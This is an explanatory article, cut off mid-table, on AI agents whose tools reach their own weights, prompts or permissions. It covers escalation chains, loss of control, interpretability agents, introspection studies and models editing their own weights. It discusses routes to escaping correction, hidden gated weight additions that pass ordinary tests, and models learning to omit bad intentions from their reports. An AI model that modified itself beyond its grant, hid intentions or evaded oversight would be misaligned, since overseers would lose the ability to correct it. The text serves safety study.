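# AI systems with tools they can use on themselves: self-access and escalation

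## What it means for an AI system to have tools that reach itself

A tool is a function outside an AI system's model that the model can call to read, compute or change something. For example, a tool may search a database, edit a file or start a training run. Some tools operate on AI systems, and a system that has one can sometimes use it on itself. It then has *self-access*, the ability to read or change, through its tools, part of what determines its own behaviour. People usually grant a tool for a limited job. If the system can use that tool to change its own abilities, goals or permissions, the result may be *escalation*, in which the system uses what it was granted to reach or do more than anyone granted it.

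The idea that machines might work on machines goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. Programs that actually edited themselves were more limited. EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its own problem-solving rules as data and could rewrite them, but it relied heavily on a user who pruned the bad rules by hand, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026). Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) took as its default scenario a single "seed" AI, designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent. *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site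 LessWrong, describes the idea more narrowly, as a general AI that keeps rewriting its own source code without human help and may start out with very little intelligence. Yudkowsky's seed AI is meant to improve itself, but the concern here can begin with a system that nobody meant for that purpose and that was given its tool for another job.

Suppose, for example, that a retailer's customer-service bot has started promising refunds the company does not give. An engineer gives a fine-tuning tool to the AI agent that does the retailer's software work and asks it to repair the bot. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, in this case conversations that get the refund policy right. The bot and the agent run on the same model. The retailer may have had good reasons for that, such as having a single contract and bill, and the engineer may not have thought about it.

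### Models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next fragment. A program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training sets the numbers inside the function, called the *weights*, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model also keeps nothing between one use and the next. For Monday's work to affect Tuesday's, another program has to store Monday's notes and put them back into the model's input.

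An *agent* is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness, is the code, prompts and settings that turn the model into an agent. The scaffold puts a description of each available tool into the model's input. To call a tool, the model produces text in an agreed format that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The scaffold recognises the format, runs or blocks the function, and adds the result to the model's input, then the loop repeats.

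When the retailer's agent fine-tunes the bot, the agent's model outputs only a few lines of text naming the training tool, a file of examples and the model to train. A separate program then does the training. People can therefore set limits in the ordinary software between the model's text and the tool's effect.

### The parts that fix an agent's behaviour

Ren and colleagues write an agent's configuration at a given moment as a pair, *A* = (*θ*, *Σ*), where *θ* is the weights and *Σ* is the scaffold. They define the scaffold as *Σ* = (*p*, *m*, *T*, *g*), meaning prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing and safety constraints. Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently because their scaffolds differ, which is how a refund bot and a software agent can share a model.

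*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the agent along similar lines but places the reward, the signal that scores the agent's behaviour, in its environment. That division works well as long as the agent cannot access the scoring. An agent that can edit the test files has that access, so a list of what self-access might affect has to include things outside the agent as the two surveys define it.

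| Part | What it is | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | The file that both the bot and the agent load |
| Prompt | Standing instructions in the model's input | An instruction to repair the bot and leave billing alone |
| Memory | Notes carried over from earlier tasks | A record of which training examples helped last time |
| Scaffold | The code and settings that run the loop | The program that reads the agent's tool calls and stops it after a set number of steps |
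| Tools | The functions the model can call | The fine-tuning tool and a file reader |
| Permissions | Authorisations for particular operations on particular objects | The right to start training jobs on the bot's model |
| Reward or tests | Whatever scores the behaviour | A set of graded conversations that the repaired bot must pass |
| Machines | The hardware, storage and network underneath | The servers that hold the weights and run both systems |

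The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, distinguishes between a system's *access* and its *permissions*. Access covers the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, including tools, while permissions are its authorisations to take specific actions. The fine-tuning tool gives the retailer's agent access to training. The credential that the engineer attached to the tool determines whether the agent may train only the bot's model or any model in the company's account. Computer security has formal models of how such rights spread.

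### What "itself" can refer to

A deployed model has no single obvious boundary, so "itself" could refer to at least four things. One is the running instance, the process now executing, with its loaded weights and the text of its current task. Another is the set of other copies, since the retailer may have hundreds of processes answering customers at once from the same weights. Editing one copy's memory leaves the others unchanged.

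The word can also refer to a checkpoint, a saved file of weights that several services load. If the fine-tuning tool overwrites the file that both systems use, the agent has retrained itself as a side effect of repairing the bot, although the instance that made the call keeps using the old weights until the file is reloaded. If the tool saves to a new file that only the bot loads, the agent stays as it was. Finally, the word can refer to the model's successor, whose training may draw on data or code that the present model produced. The agent's refund examples could end up in that training set without changing the present agent.

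Training can change what a model takes "I" to refer to. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to identify with different things, including the weights, the running process and the whole model family. The 1,200 training dialogues for each self-conception stated what the model is and when it ends, but expressed no wishes or intentions. Before this training, the models accepted an identical deployment as "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterward, the versions trained to identify with their weights did so in 70% of answers, while those trained to identify with the running process never did.

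The difference also affected their choices. Versions that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the untrained models to reject a proposal to delete every copy of those weights. But they approved their own shutdown in 74% of answers when an identical deployment would take over the work, compared with 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. When given control over a successor, versions whose "self" could exist in several places at once tended to build it as their own continuation. Hao and Ho collected these choices in written scenarios, which is quite different from observing a model with a live tool. Still, some versions evidently treated as an ending the same operation that others considered minor.

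Self-access depends only on what a tool's effects reach. An agent that overwrites the shared checkpoint has changed the weights it will next run on, whether or not anything inside it represents that file as its own.

### Reading, writing and lasting change

A tool that only reads, such as one that displays the agent's prompt, lists its permissions or examines the activity inside its network, changes none of the eight parts. But its output enters the model's input and can shape what the agent writes next. For example, the retailer's agent might open the graded conversations before it picks its training examples, then pick ones that closely match them. The bot would pass the tests but might still mishandle every refund question they leave out.

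Tools that write to the system differ in how long their effects last. Ren and colleagues separate an agent's configuration from its ephemeral state, which includes intermediate plans and short-term working notes. That state can alter behaviour a great deal but typically disappears when the task ends. *Self-modification*, by contrast, is a change a system makes to its own weights, scaffold, memory, tools or goals that persists beyond the current task. A persistent change need not be permanent, since someone can restore an old prompt in a minute. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight updates, which require more computing and alter the model's behaviour broadly.

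An agent also has more control over changes to its prompt than over changes to its weights. It can rewrite its prompt directly and know exactly what the new text contains. To change its weights, it supplies examples, and a training algorithm works out how to adjust an enormous set of numbers. The retailer's agent would control the inputs to the training run but have much less control over the resulting model.

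Gao and colleagues apply a stricter test, counting a change as self-evolution only if it arises from the agent's own experience, persists, and has the explicit objective of improving future performance. An agent that accidentally overwrote the shared checkpoint would fail that test, but it would still have modified itself, and an engineer would still have to deal with the consequences.

### The worry in six steps

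The worry is a chain of six steps, and each of them can fail.

1. *Someone grants a narrow tool.* The engineer gives the agent the fine-tuning tool. She could instead run the training herself and let the agent do no more than propose examples.
2. *The tool reaches part of the system.* The bot and the agent load one checkpoint, and the tool can write to it. The step fails if the tool can write only to a separate copy.
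3. *The system uses the tool that way.* The agent trains the shared checkpoint, on purpose or by mistake. The step fails if the agent keeps to the bot's copy.
4. *The change persists.* The new weights outlast the task. The step fails if the company reloads a clean checkpoint before the new weights come into use.
5. *The change widens what the system can do.* Perhaps the training also wears away the agent's habit of asking before it runs a risky command. The step fails if the change makes no difference to the agent's reach, or makes the agent worse.
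6. *People can no longer correct the result.* The step fails if the engineer notices the problem and restores the old weights.

The fifth step, escalation, covers two kinds of growth. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, distinguish a system that acquires external assets, such as network access or higher permissions, from one that modifies its internal capabilities. One can lead to the other. For example, an agent that no longer asks before running commands may go on to collect credentials.

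The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that would have to be present for people to lose control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity (a tendency to act in harmful ways) and an enabling deployment environment. People decide whether to grant the tool and what it can reach before the agent does anything, so both belong to the deployment environment. Whether the agent uses the tool on itself depends mainly on propensity, although it could do so by accident. Deliberate use also requires a capability the report calls situational awareness, which includes being able to use information about the processes that can modify the system. Whether the change persists depends largely on the environment, including backups and restart schedules, while whether it widens the system's powers depends chiefly on capability. All three factors affect whether the system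 escapes correction, since that depends on its ability to evade correction, its tendency to do so, and the means of correction people have kept.

If each of the six steps in this chain had a 90% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier steps had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed a little more than half the time. If each had a 50% chance, the whole chain would succeed less than 2% of the time. These figures are only illustrations. In practice, an agent may call a tool thousands of times, which gives the chain many chances to succeed. A company that is careless about what its tools can reach is also probably careless about backups, so its safeguards may well fail together.

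### When people have lost control

If the sixth step succeeds, people have lost control of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as cases where at least one general-purpose system is running "outside of anyone's control" and people could get control back only at extreme cost, or not at all. It discusses *active* loss of control, in which systems act in ways that undermine human control, rather than the *passive* kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control erodes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and bases its incident response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

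Other definitions are less strict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say it occurs when the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. Suppose the retailer's agent behaves erratically after the training run, and the engineers can neither predict nor steer it. They have lost control by the first definition. But if they can restore last week's checkpoint in an afternoon, the case falls far short of the Safety Report's definition, and it also doesn't meet the one that matters for the sixth step, which requires that people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop the system.

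It also matters who "people" refers to. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is relative, so one group may have it in a situation where another has lost it. The retailer might be locked out of its own agent while the cloud company that owns the servers could still switch them off. The retailer would then have lost control of the agent, but by the Safety Report's wording there would be no loss of control, because the agent would not yet be outside *anyone's* control.

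## Tools for inspecting the model's own workings

Before she lets anyone retrain the bot, the retailer's engineer might want to know why it promises refunds. The bot's conversations show what it does, but the cause is somewhere in its network. *Interpretability* is the study of which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. Interpretability tools read the network or temporarily disturb it during an experiment, without changing the stored weights. The bot and the software agent load the same weights, so an agent that uses such a tool on the bot is also examining itself.

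### How people look inside a network

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every fragment of the text has a long list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer transforms. Unlike the weights, the activations differ from one text to the next. Anyone who has the weights can print all the activations, but a single number rarely means much, because the same unit in a network tends to serve several unrelated purposes.

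One tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from the model's activations, such as whether the text is in French. Another is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few *features* from a very large dictionary. Many of these features match recognisable concepts. Researchers can test a feature by *steering*, which means adding its direction to the activations and seeing how the output changes. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *αd*, where *h* is the activations at one point in the text, *d* is the feature's direction and *α* sets the strength.

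Activation patching tests which parts of the network matter for a task. For example, a model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model on that sentence and on a version in which Mary gives the drink, then copies one component's output from the second run into the first. If the answer moves towards "John", the component carries information about who gave the drink. The components that together perform a task are called its *circuit*.

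### What AI agents can do with these tools

In 2023 OpenAI used its model GPT-4 to write short explanations of what single neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 respond to. People designed the procedure, and GPT-4 carried out one step. Agents now choose the experiments as well. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 four tools, including one for patching, and asked it to explain the components of six circuits that human researchers had already described. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component, and its explanations often matched the published ones.

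The agent's results are less impressive than they sound, because the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. A version that received a fixed set of results and interpreted them in a single pass did about as well as the agent. Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time. However, in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) got better explanations from repeated testing than from one-shot labels, so the value of autonomy here is still unclear.

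Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, reduced the memorisation problem by using 84 small networks, each trained to carry out a known short program. The best of four models assigned 79% of the 163 components to the correct role out of five, and another model correctly described the overall task for 83% of the networks. The models' free-text descriptions of components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started from a sensible hypothesis but made mistakes in testing it. For instance, only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code finished without an error. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly.

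In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), Tan, He and colleagues asked ten agents to search a dictionary of 131,072 features in Gemma-2-9B for the one that best represents a given concept. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features experts picked. Agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts (92.9 against 98.9) but did much worse at finding features that steer the model (31.5 against 57.8).

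The quality of the work varied even within one model. Claude Opus 5 tested its candidate for a "cat" feature on the phrase "Copycat killer" and rejected the candidate because it responded more strongly to that phrase than to real cats. But when looking for a Portuguese feature, the model chose one that had responded more strongly to English in its own test. Scores rose with general ability (a rank correlation of 0.80), so later models will probably do better.

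Developers want such agents mainly as auditors. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, gives an investigator agent a choice of tools and has it look for hidden behaviours in other models. Tools for reading activations may not help much with this. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) have not clearly improved interpretability agents.

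These agents were all large models examining smaller, mostly older models rather than their own networks, and people had already located the circuit or built the dictionary of features. The retailer's agent would have to do that work itself, on a much larger network, before it could learn anything comparable about its own weights.

### From reading a network to rewriting it

The 2023 LessWrong post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* discusses what would happen if a system became very good at inspecting its own workings. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. The author had taken down an earlier version after a reader warned that it might give someone the idea, then reposted an expanded version when OpenAI announced that it was using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2.

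Improving a neural network usually means training it, which is slow and expensive. The author argues that an AGI that understood its own network could work out the algorithms the network had learned, write them as ordinary code, and swap that code in for parts of the network. Code is much easier to reason about than billions of weights, so the AGI could improve the code just by thinking about it, and the improved AGI could do the same again. The author calls this "foom", slang for a very fast, self-feeding rise in intelligence. Limits on computing power would do little to slow it, because the system would need no new training runs. The training that had made the old network safe might not constrain the new system at all.

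The post lists eight assumptions, which in plainer words are:

1. A system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its *alignment* does, meaning its pursuit of the goals its makers intended.
2. Improvement through better algorithms can feed itself, with each gain leading to more than one further gain.
3. Intelligence can go much higher than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, can take it.
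4. Algorithms recovered from a network would run efficiently enough that near-future hardware wouldn't hold them back much.
5. It is possible to turn neural networks into algorithms.
6. Algorithms are easier to reason about than a network's weights.
7. Using an AGI to solve interpretability might teach people little about how to align AGIs, or even about how to align that one.
8. Powerful AGIs will be widespread before anyone solves interpretability or alignment.

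The author considers the fourth assumption perhaps the shakiest, since the chips that run neural networks are already extremely good at the multiplications involved. It depends heavily on what the fifth assumption means. The argument requires turning a network into an algorithm that is short enough to understand and efficient enough to run. A network is already an algorithm in one sense, a very long list of multiplications, additions and a few other operations, but writing out that list would gain nothing.

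Such versions exist for some small networks. In the comments, the author points to a small model that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic used to add hours on a clock. Researchers found that it used a roundabout method based on trigonometry, although a few lines of code would do the same job. More recently, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presented a general procedure for translating small trained networks into programs, which are often short and readable. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a network designed for that purpose. But the first paper used algorithmic and formal-language tasks, which are the most likely to have a short program, so we can infer little from its results about a network that can write a legal brief.

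In the main reply, a commenter who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades made a similar point. They agreed that networks do arithmetic wastefully but thought that most of cognition is different. For example, a program can easily search through the possible steps of a plan, but a good planner also needs to know which steps look promising, and that judgement draws on a huge number of learned associations. If those have no compact form, code can't replace them efficiently. Fixed code would also lose the network's ability to keep learning. The commenter concluded that this was one more route to self-improvement and a minor concern compared with others, partly because an unaligned system that already outclassed people might not need to improve itself to be dangerous.

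The author answered that evolution never produced steel bones because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, and that training may miss better designs for the same reason. A designer who understood the network could go straight to those designs. The author added that the system could leave the parts that were awkward to convert as a network.

Converting only part of the network to code limits the speedup. Suppose code could take over a share *p* of the network's computation and run in no time. The system would then run 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. If *p* is 10%, the gain is only about 11%. Doubling the speed requires 50%, and a tenfold gain requires 90%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the rewritten parts might also work better. But an agent can already call a calculator or run a search program as a tool, so it gets much of the benefit in the easy cases without understanding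 its own network. The commenter seems right about the size of the problem for now. A demonstration that code can take over the judgement as well as the arithmetic would change this, but the author concedes that nothing hand-written comes close even to GPT-2.

The post accepts interpretability, including some automation of it through narrow tools that help people, and its author hoped for enough interpretability to detect deceit. It objects to giving the work to a general system that could apply what it learns to itself, and calls for rules against that. This line has become hard to draw. Tan and colleagues ran their agents inside Codex and Cursor, both general coding products, so a general system was using a narrow tool.

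### Hyper-introspection

In 2025 another LessWrong contributor described a danger, which they called *hyper-introspection*, that doesn't require anyone to turn a network into code. It combines three abilities. The first is low-level access, through tools that query the system's own weights, activations, attention patterns and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights). The second is tracing a particular mistake or bias to the part of the network or the training that caused it. The third is using that diagnosis to propose changes to the weights, and perhaps to make them. A single model need not have all three abilities, since a model with tools and a second model to supervise it would also count.

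The retailer's agent would qualify if it could trace the false refund promises to a batch of old training conversations and recommend a specific correction. The contributor acknowledges that this might be useful. The worry is that people understand these systems too poorly to tell a good proposal from a bad one, especially if the system understood itself better than they did.

The post's most interesting claim is that a developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps those whose internal reports show no sign of bad intentions will keep two kinds: versions that have no bad intentions, and versions that have them but whose reports leave them out. The developer can't tell the two apart from the reports alone, so repeated selection will favour whichever kind is easier for training to produce. The contributor compares this with a problem OpenAI had described in training on a model's *chain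 of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises bad thoughts in that reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing them down.

Rewarding a model for reporting that it did nothing wrong encourages concealment. Developers should be able to discourage this by rewarding accurate reports instead, provided that they have some independent way to check them. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li argues for roughly this kind of training. For example, if a medical model changes its diagnosis because the user suggested an answer, Li wants the model trained to report that the suggestion caused the change.

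There is some evidence that models can learn to report accurately on their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own computations did so more accurately than other models trained to explain the same computations. They also matched a simple baseline with 0.8% of its training data. However, developers can independently check a model's explanations only on questions that interpretability can already answer, which are the questions where they least need those explanations. It is unknown whether honesty learned on these questions would extend to others.

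One objection to the 2025 post is that opaque systems are harder to oversee, so overseers may need this access. The objection appeared in a critique that the contributor had asked a language model to write. The contributor's published answer is that people shouldn't build systems smarter than themselves. For present systems, the contributor would rather see work on how humans can oversee them in use than on tools that also make them more capable.

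That answer doesn't really meet the objection, because it argues against building such systems, and a developer who builds one anyway still has to decide whether to look inside it. The post makes a stronger case for the narrower point that a system's oversight of itself is of little use if nobody else can check it. The post is explicitly speculative and gives no probabilities for its outcomes.

### How accurately models report their own states

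A model might not need a tool to learn about its internals if it could report them directly. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be introspection. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that it would only be self-monitoring, because a language model has no persisting subject to do the introspecting. For oversight, the important question is whether the reports are accurate, which researchers can measure by planting a known state in the network and asking the model about it.

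Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several Claude models could detect concepts injected into their activations, using 50 words. For each word, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a direction that represented that word. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its network, added the direction to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. A successful answer had to be coherent, affirm that there was an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identify the thought correctly. The order was required so that the model couldn't infer the injection from its own output.

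Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to notice one. So the reports depend on the internal state, though Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail.

It is less clear what the models are detecting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. The Qwen model detected 54% of injections at its best layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple".

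*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without directly altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish injection from prompting. The models may be detecting that something is odd without detecting that someone has altered their internal state.

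The clearest negative result is in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Ferrara altered one part of the computation of eight open-weight models in some runs but not others, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The score was the probability that an altered run would produce a stronger "yes" than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5. In a study of more than 78,000 measurements, the models' reports scored about 0.5007.

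Simple probes still detected the alterations, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so the information was present in the models. A model trained for this kind of report was almost perfect. These were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion weights, so the result doesn't contradict Lindsey's. In a related experiment, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. The model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

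Small changes in an experiment's set-up can greatly change the results. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences inside a 32-billion-weight model and asked the model which one it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later. A probe reached 99.1% when the change was at the first layer. Probes also found the disturbed sentence at better than chance in networks with random, untrained weights, which suggests that the disturbance is fairly easy to detect and that detecting it doesn't require broad access to one's own computations.

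A model's denial is also weak evidence that nothing is there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that removing the internal direction behind a model's refusals raised its detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. The model could evidently detect many injections that it had denied. An engineer who has the weights should therefore trust a well-tested probe over the model's own account. The retailer's agent, too, would probably learn more about its own network by running a probe on the bot than by answering questions about itself.

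## Tools for changing the model's own weights

Suppose the retailer's agent has traced the false refund promises to something in the network it shares with the bot. To fix the cause, it has to change the weights. It could fine-tune the network on existing conversations, fine-tune it on conversations the agent writes itself, or edit the numbers in the weights file directly. These methods differ in how much the agent decides and in what an engineer would notice during the change.

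### Running a fine-tuning job

Fine-tuning makes many small corrections. The training program gives the model the start of an example, such as a customer's question about a late refund, and records the probability that the model assigns to each fragment of the correct reply. The *loss* for a fragment is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is zero if the model was certain of the right fragment and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program then calculates the *gradient*, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally, it moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

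*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the weights, *L* is the loss and *η* is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. A program called an *optimiser* applies this rule, usually in a refined form, to one batch of examples after another.

Many fine-tuning jobs keep the original weights fixed and train a small addition to them. The most common method, *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), adds to a weight matrix *W* the product *BA* of two thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. The retailer could keep this addition in a file that only the bot uses, which would leave the agent unchanged unless someone merged the addition into the shared checkpoint.

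Fine-tuning is the easiest route for an agent because existing software does nearly all the work. The agent needs some examples, a few settings and permission to start the job, but it doesn't need to understand its own network. However, training adjusts whatever lowers the loss, so it can also change behavior outside the intended task. For example, if a software agent fine-tunes its own model on customer-service conversations in which the bot always does what the customer asks without a further question, the model may become less inclined to ask questions in general, including when it runs the agent.

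### Writing one's own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system in which a model writes *self-edits* consisting of synthetic training data and settings for the training run. An ordinary LoRA job then trains the model on that data with those settings. According to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), SEAL first teaches the model to write useful self-edits through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

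Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Editing* that the model in SEAL chooses what to train on, but the gradient still determines how each weight changes. They add that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode. This adaptation therefore isn't self-modification in the sense used here, but it would be if an operator saved the adapted weights.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model can use feedback from a task to decide how to update its own weights. Earlier work had usually fixed the strategy by hand. To keep the problem manageable, they allowed one round of self-improvement and one kind of training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of a text.

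The retailer's agent might use this route if it had too few real conversations about refunds. It could write a thousand more, covering cases that no customer has raised yet. An engineer with enough time could read them before training started, which is an advantage over the other two routes. But she would be checking only the examples, not the resulting model, and training on self-written data can erode safe behaviour that nobody meant to change.

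### Editing the numbers directly

A model's weights are stored as large tables of numbers. Any program with write access can change them, but it is hard to know which numbers to change. Researchers have edited weights for some years, for example to alter a single fact that a model has stored, but they chose which behaviour to change, which layers to edit and how strong to make the edit themselves.

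In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a language model could make those choices for another network. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a 0.8-billion-weight model's mathematics without training it. According to *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra traced the small model's failures to one direction in two of its layers and removed that direction, which changed 0.016% of the weights. The small model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

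Removing or weakening a direction takes one line of algebra. A layer turns a list of numbers *x* into an output *Wx*, which it adds to the model's activations. Let *u* be a direction of length one. The amount of the output that points along *u* is *u*ᵀ*Wx*. The edit replaces the matrix as follows:

*W* ← *W* − *αuu*ᵀ*W*

The layer's new output is *Wx* − *αu*(*u*ᵀ*Wx*), so its component along *u* shrinks by a fraction *α* and everything at right angles to *u* is unchanged. For example, if the original output is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), then *α* = 0.05 gives (2.85, 4) and *α* = 1 gives (0, 4).

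An edit to the weights applies to every text the model later processes, with no extra tool, unlike steering, which stops when the researcher turns it off. The edit has the form of a rank-one LoRA update, with *B* = −*αu* and *A* = *u*ᵀ*W*, so a training run and a direct edit can produce the same kind of file. Training computes the numbers from examples, using gradients, while a direct editor measures *u*, picks *α* and writes the result.

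An agent that edits its weights directly knows exactly what it has changed in them, which it doesn't know after a training run. But nobody can tell from the numbers how the change will affect the model's behaviour, so the agent has to run the edited model to find out.

Direct edits can also add abilities. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code edited the weights of a small open model to add abilities the model lacked, such as multiplication. The agent added components to existing layers behind gates that stay at exactly zero except on a particular kind of text, so on unrelated text the edited model computes what the original does. The agent worked from a manual of procedures developed in earlier sessions, but for two of the tasks the manual stated only what to compute, and the agent designed the circuit itself. The additions gave the model specific skills without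 making it better in general. An unwanted addition built in the same way would be hard to find with ordinary tests, since it would do nothing during most of them.

### A model at work on its own weights

In both of those cases a strong model edited a much weaker one. Fan and colleagues instead had models edit their own weights. They used four models from the open-weight Qwen3.5 family, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. In the opening message, they told each model that the weights were its own and asked it to become better at competition mathematics by changing them.

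The model began with its graded answers to 256 practice problems. At each turn it could run Python code that read or replaced its weights, answer practice problems with or without its current edit, or read its activations on texts of its choice. It was limited to 200 code runs and 20 forward passes, where a "forward pass" here means one request that could cover up to 512 answers. The software blocked gradients, optimisers and internet access. It also blocked edits to the layers that turn text into numbers and back, and edits that only multiplied a whole matrix by a constant.

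The instance that did the editing kept its original weights throughout the session. Its edits affected only the separate runs it requested, so a bad edit couldn't damage the reasoning the instance needed to correct it.

To find out whether an edit helped, the model ran a *paired test*, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems. Let *g*⁰ᵢⱼ be 1 if the unedited version's *j*-th answer to problem *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *g*¹ᵢⱼ be the same for the edited version. With *m* problems and *n* answers to each:

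*d*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*g*¹ᵢⱼ − *g*⁰ᵢⱼ)

*δ* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ

SE = √[ Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *δ*)² / (*m*(*m* − 1)) ]

The first line gives the change on one problem, and the second averages it over all the problems. The third is the standard error, which estimates how far *δ* might be off because the test used only some of the possible problems. Suppose each version answers each of four problems twice. The edited version gets one more answer right on two of the problems and the same number right on the other two, so the four values of *d* are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Then *δ* is 0.25, an apparent gain of 25 percentage points, but the standard error is about 0.14. The gain is less than two standard errors from zero, so it could easily be due to chance.

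Comparing the versions on the same problems ensures that neither gets an easier set. The versions also start from the same random seeds, but this helps less than one might expect, because even two runs of identical weights with the same seed begin alike and then diverge. A single answer that changes from wrong to right is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

For example, in one session the 27-billion-weight model was limited to 4,096 *tokens*, or text fragments, per answer. Of the practice answers, 80.5% ran out of tokens, but 96% of those that finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers, found the largest differences in the late layers, and weakened the corresponding direction in layer 56 of 64, then in layer 48. Most of its tests showed that these edits made results worse.

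The model then guessed that the habit might start earlier. It estimated a direction in layer 8 from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and weakened it by 5% in the two matrices that write the layer's output. The edit did better in three tests in a row, and the model submitted it. Fan and colleagues then compared the versions on 490 problems not used in any session, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, which was only just statistically significant.

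### How much the edits helped

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. They reserved 300 practice problems that the model could neither read nor use. Before the model submitted an edit, their software tested the edit once on 256 of these problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. They reported the first eight sessions under this procedure.

| Session | The model's edit | Decision | Change on the 490 unseen problems |
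|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in seven layers | Submitted | +0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2 | Subtracted five times a measured direction in layer 63 | Submitted | +4.0 points |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | Withdrew | None |
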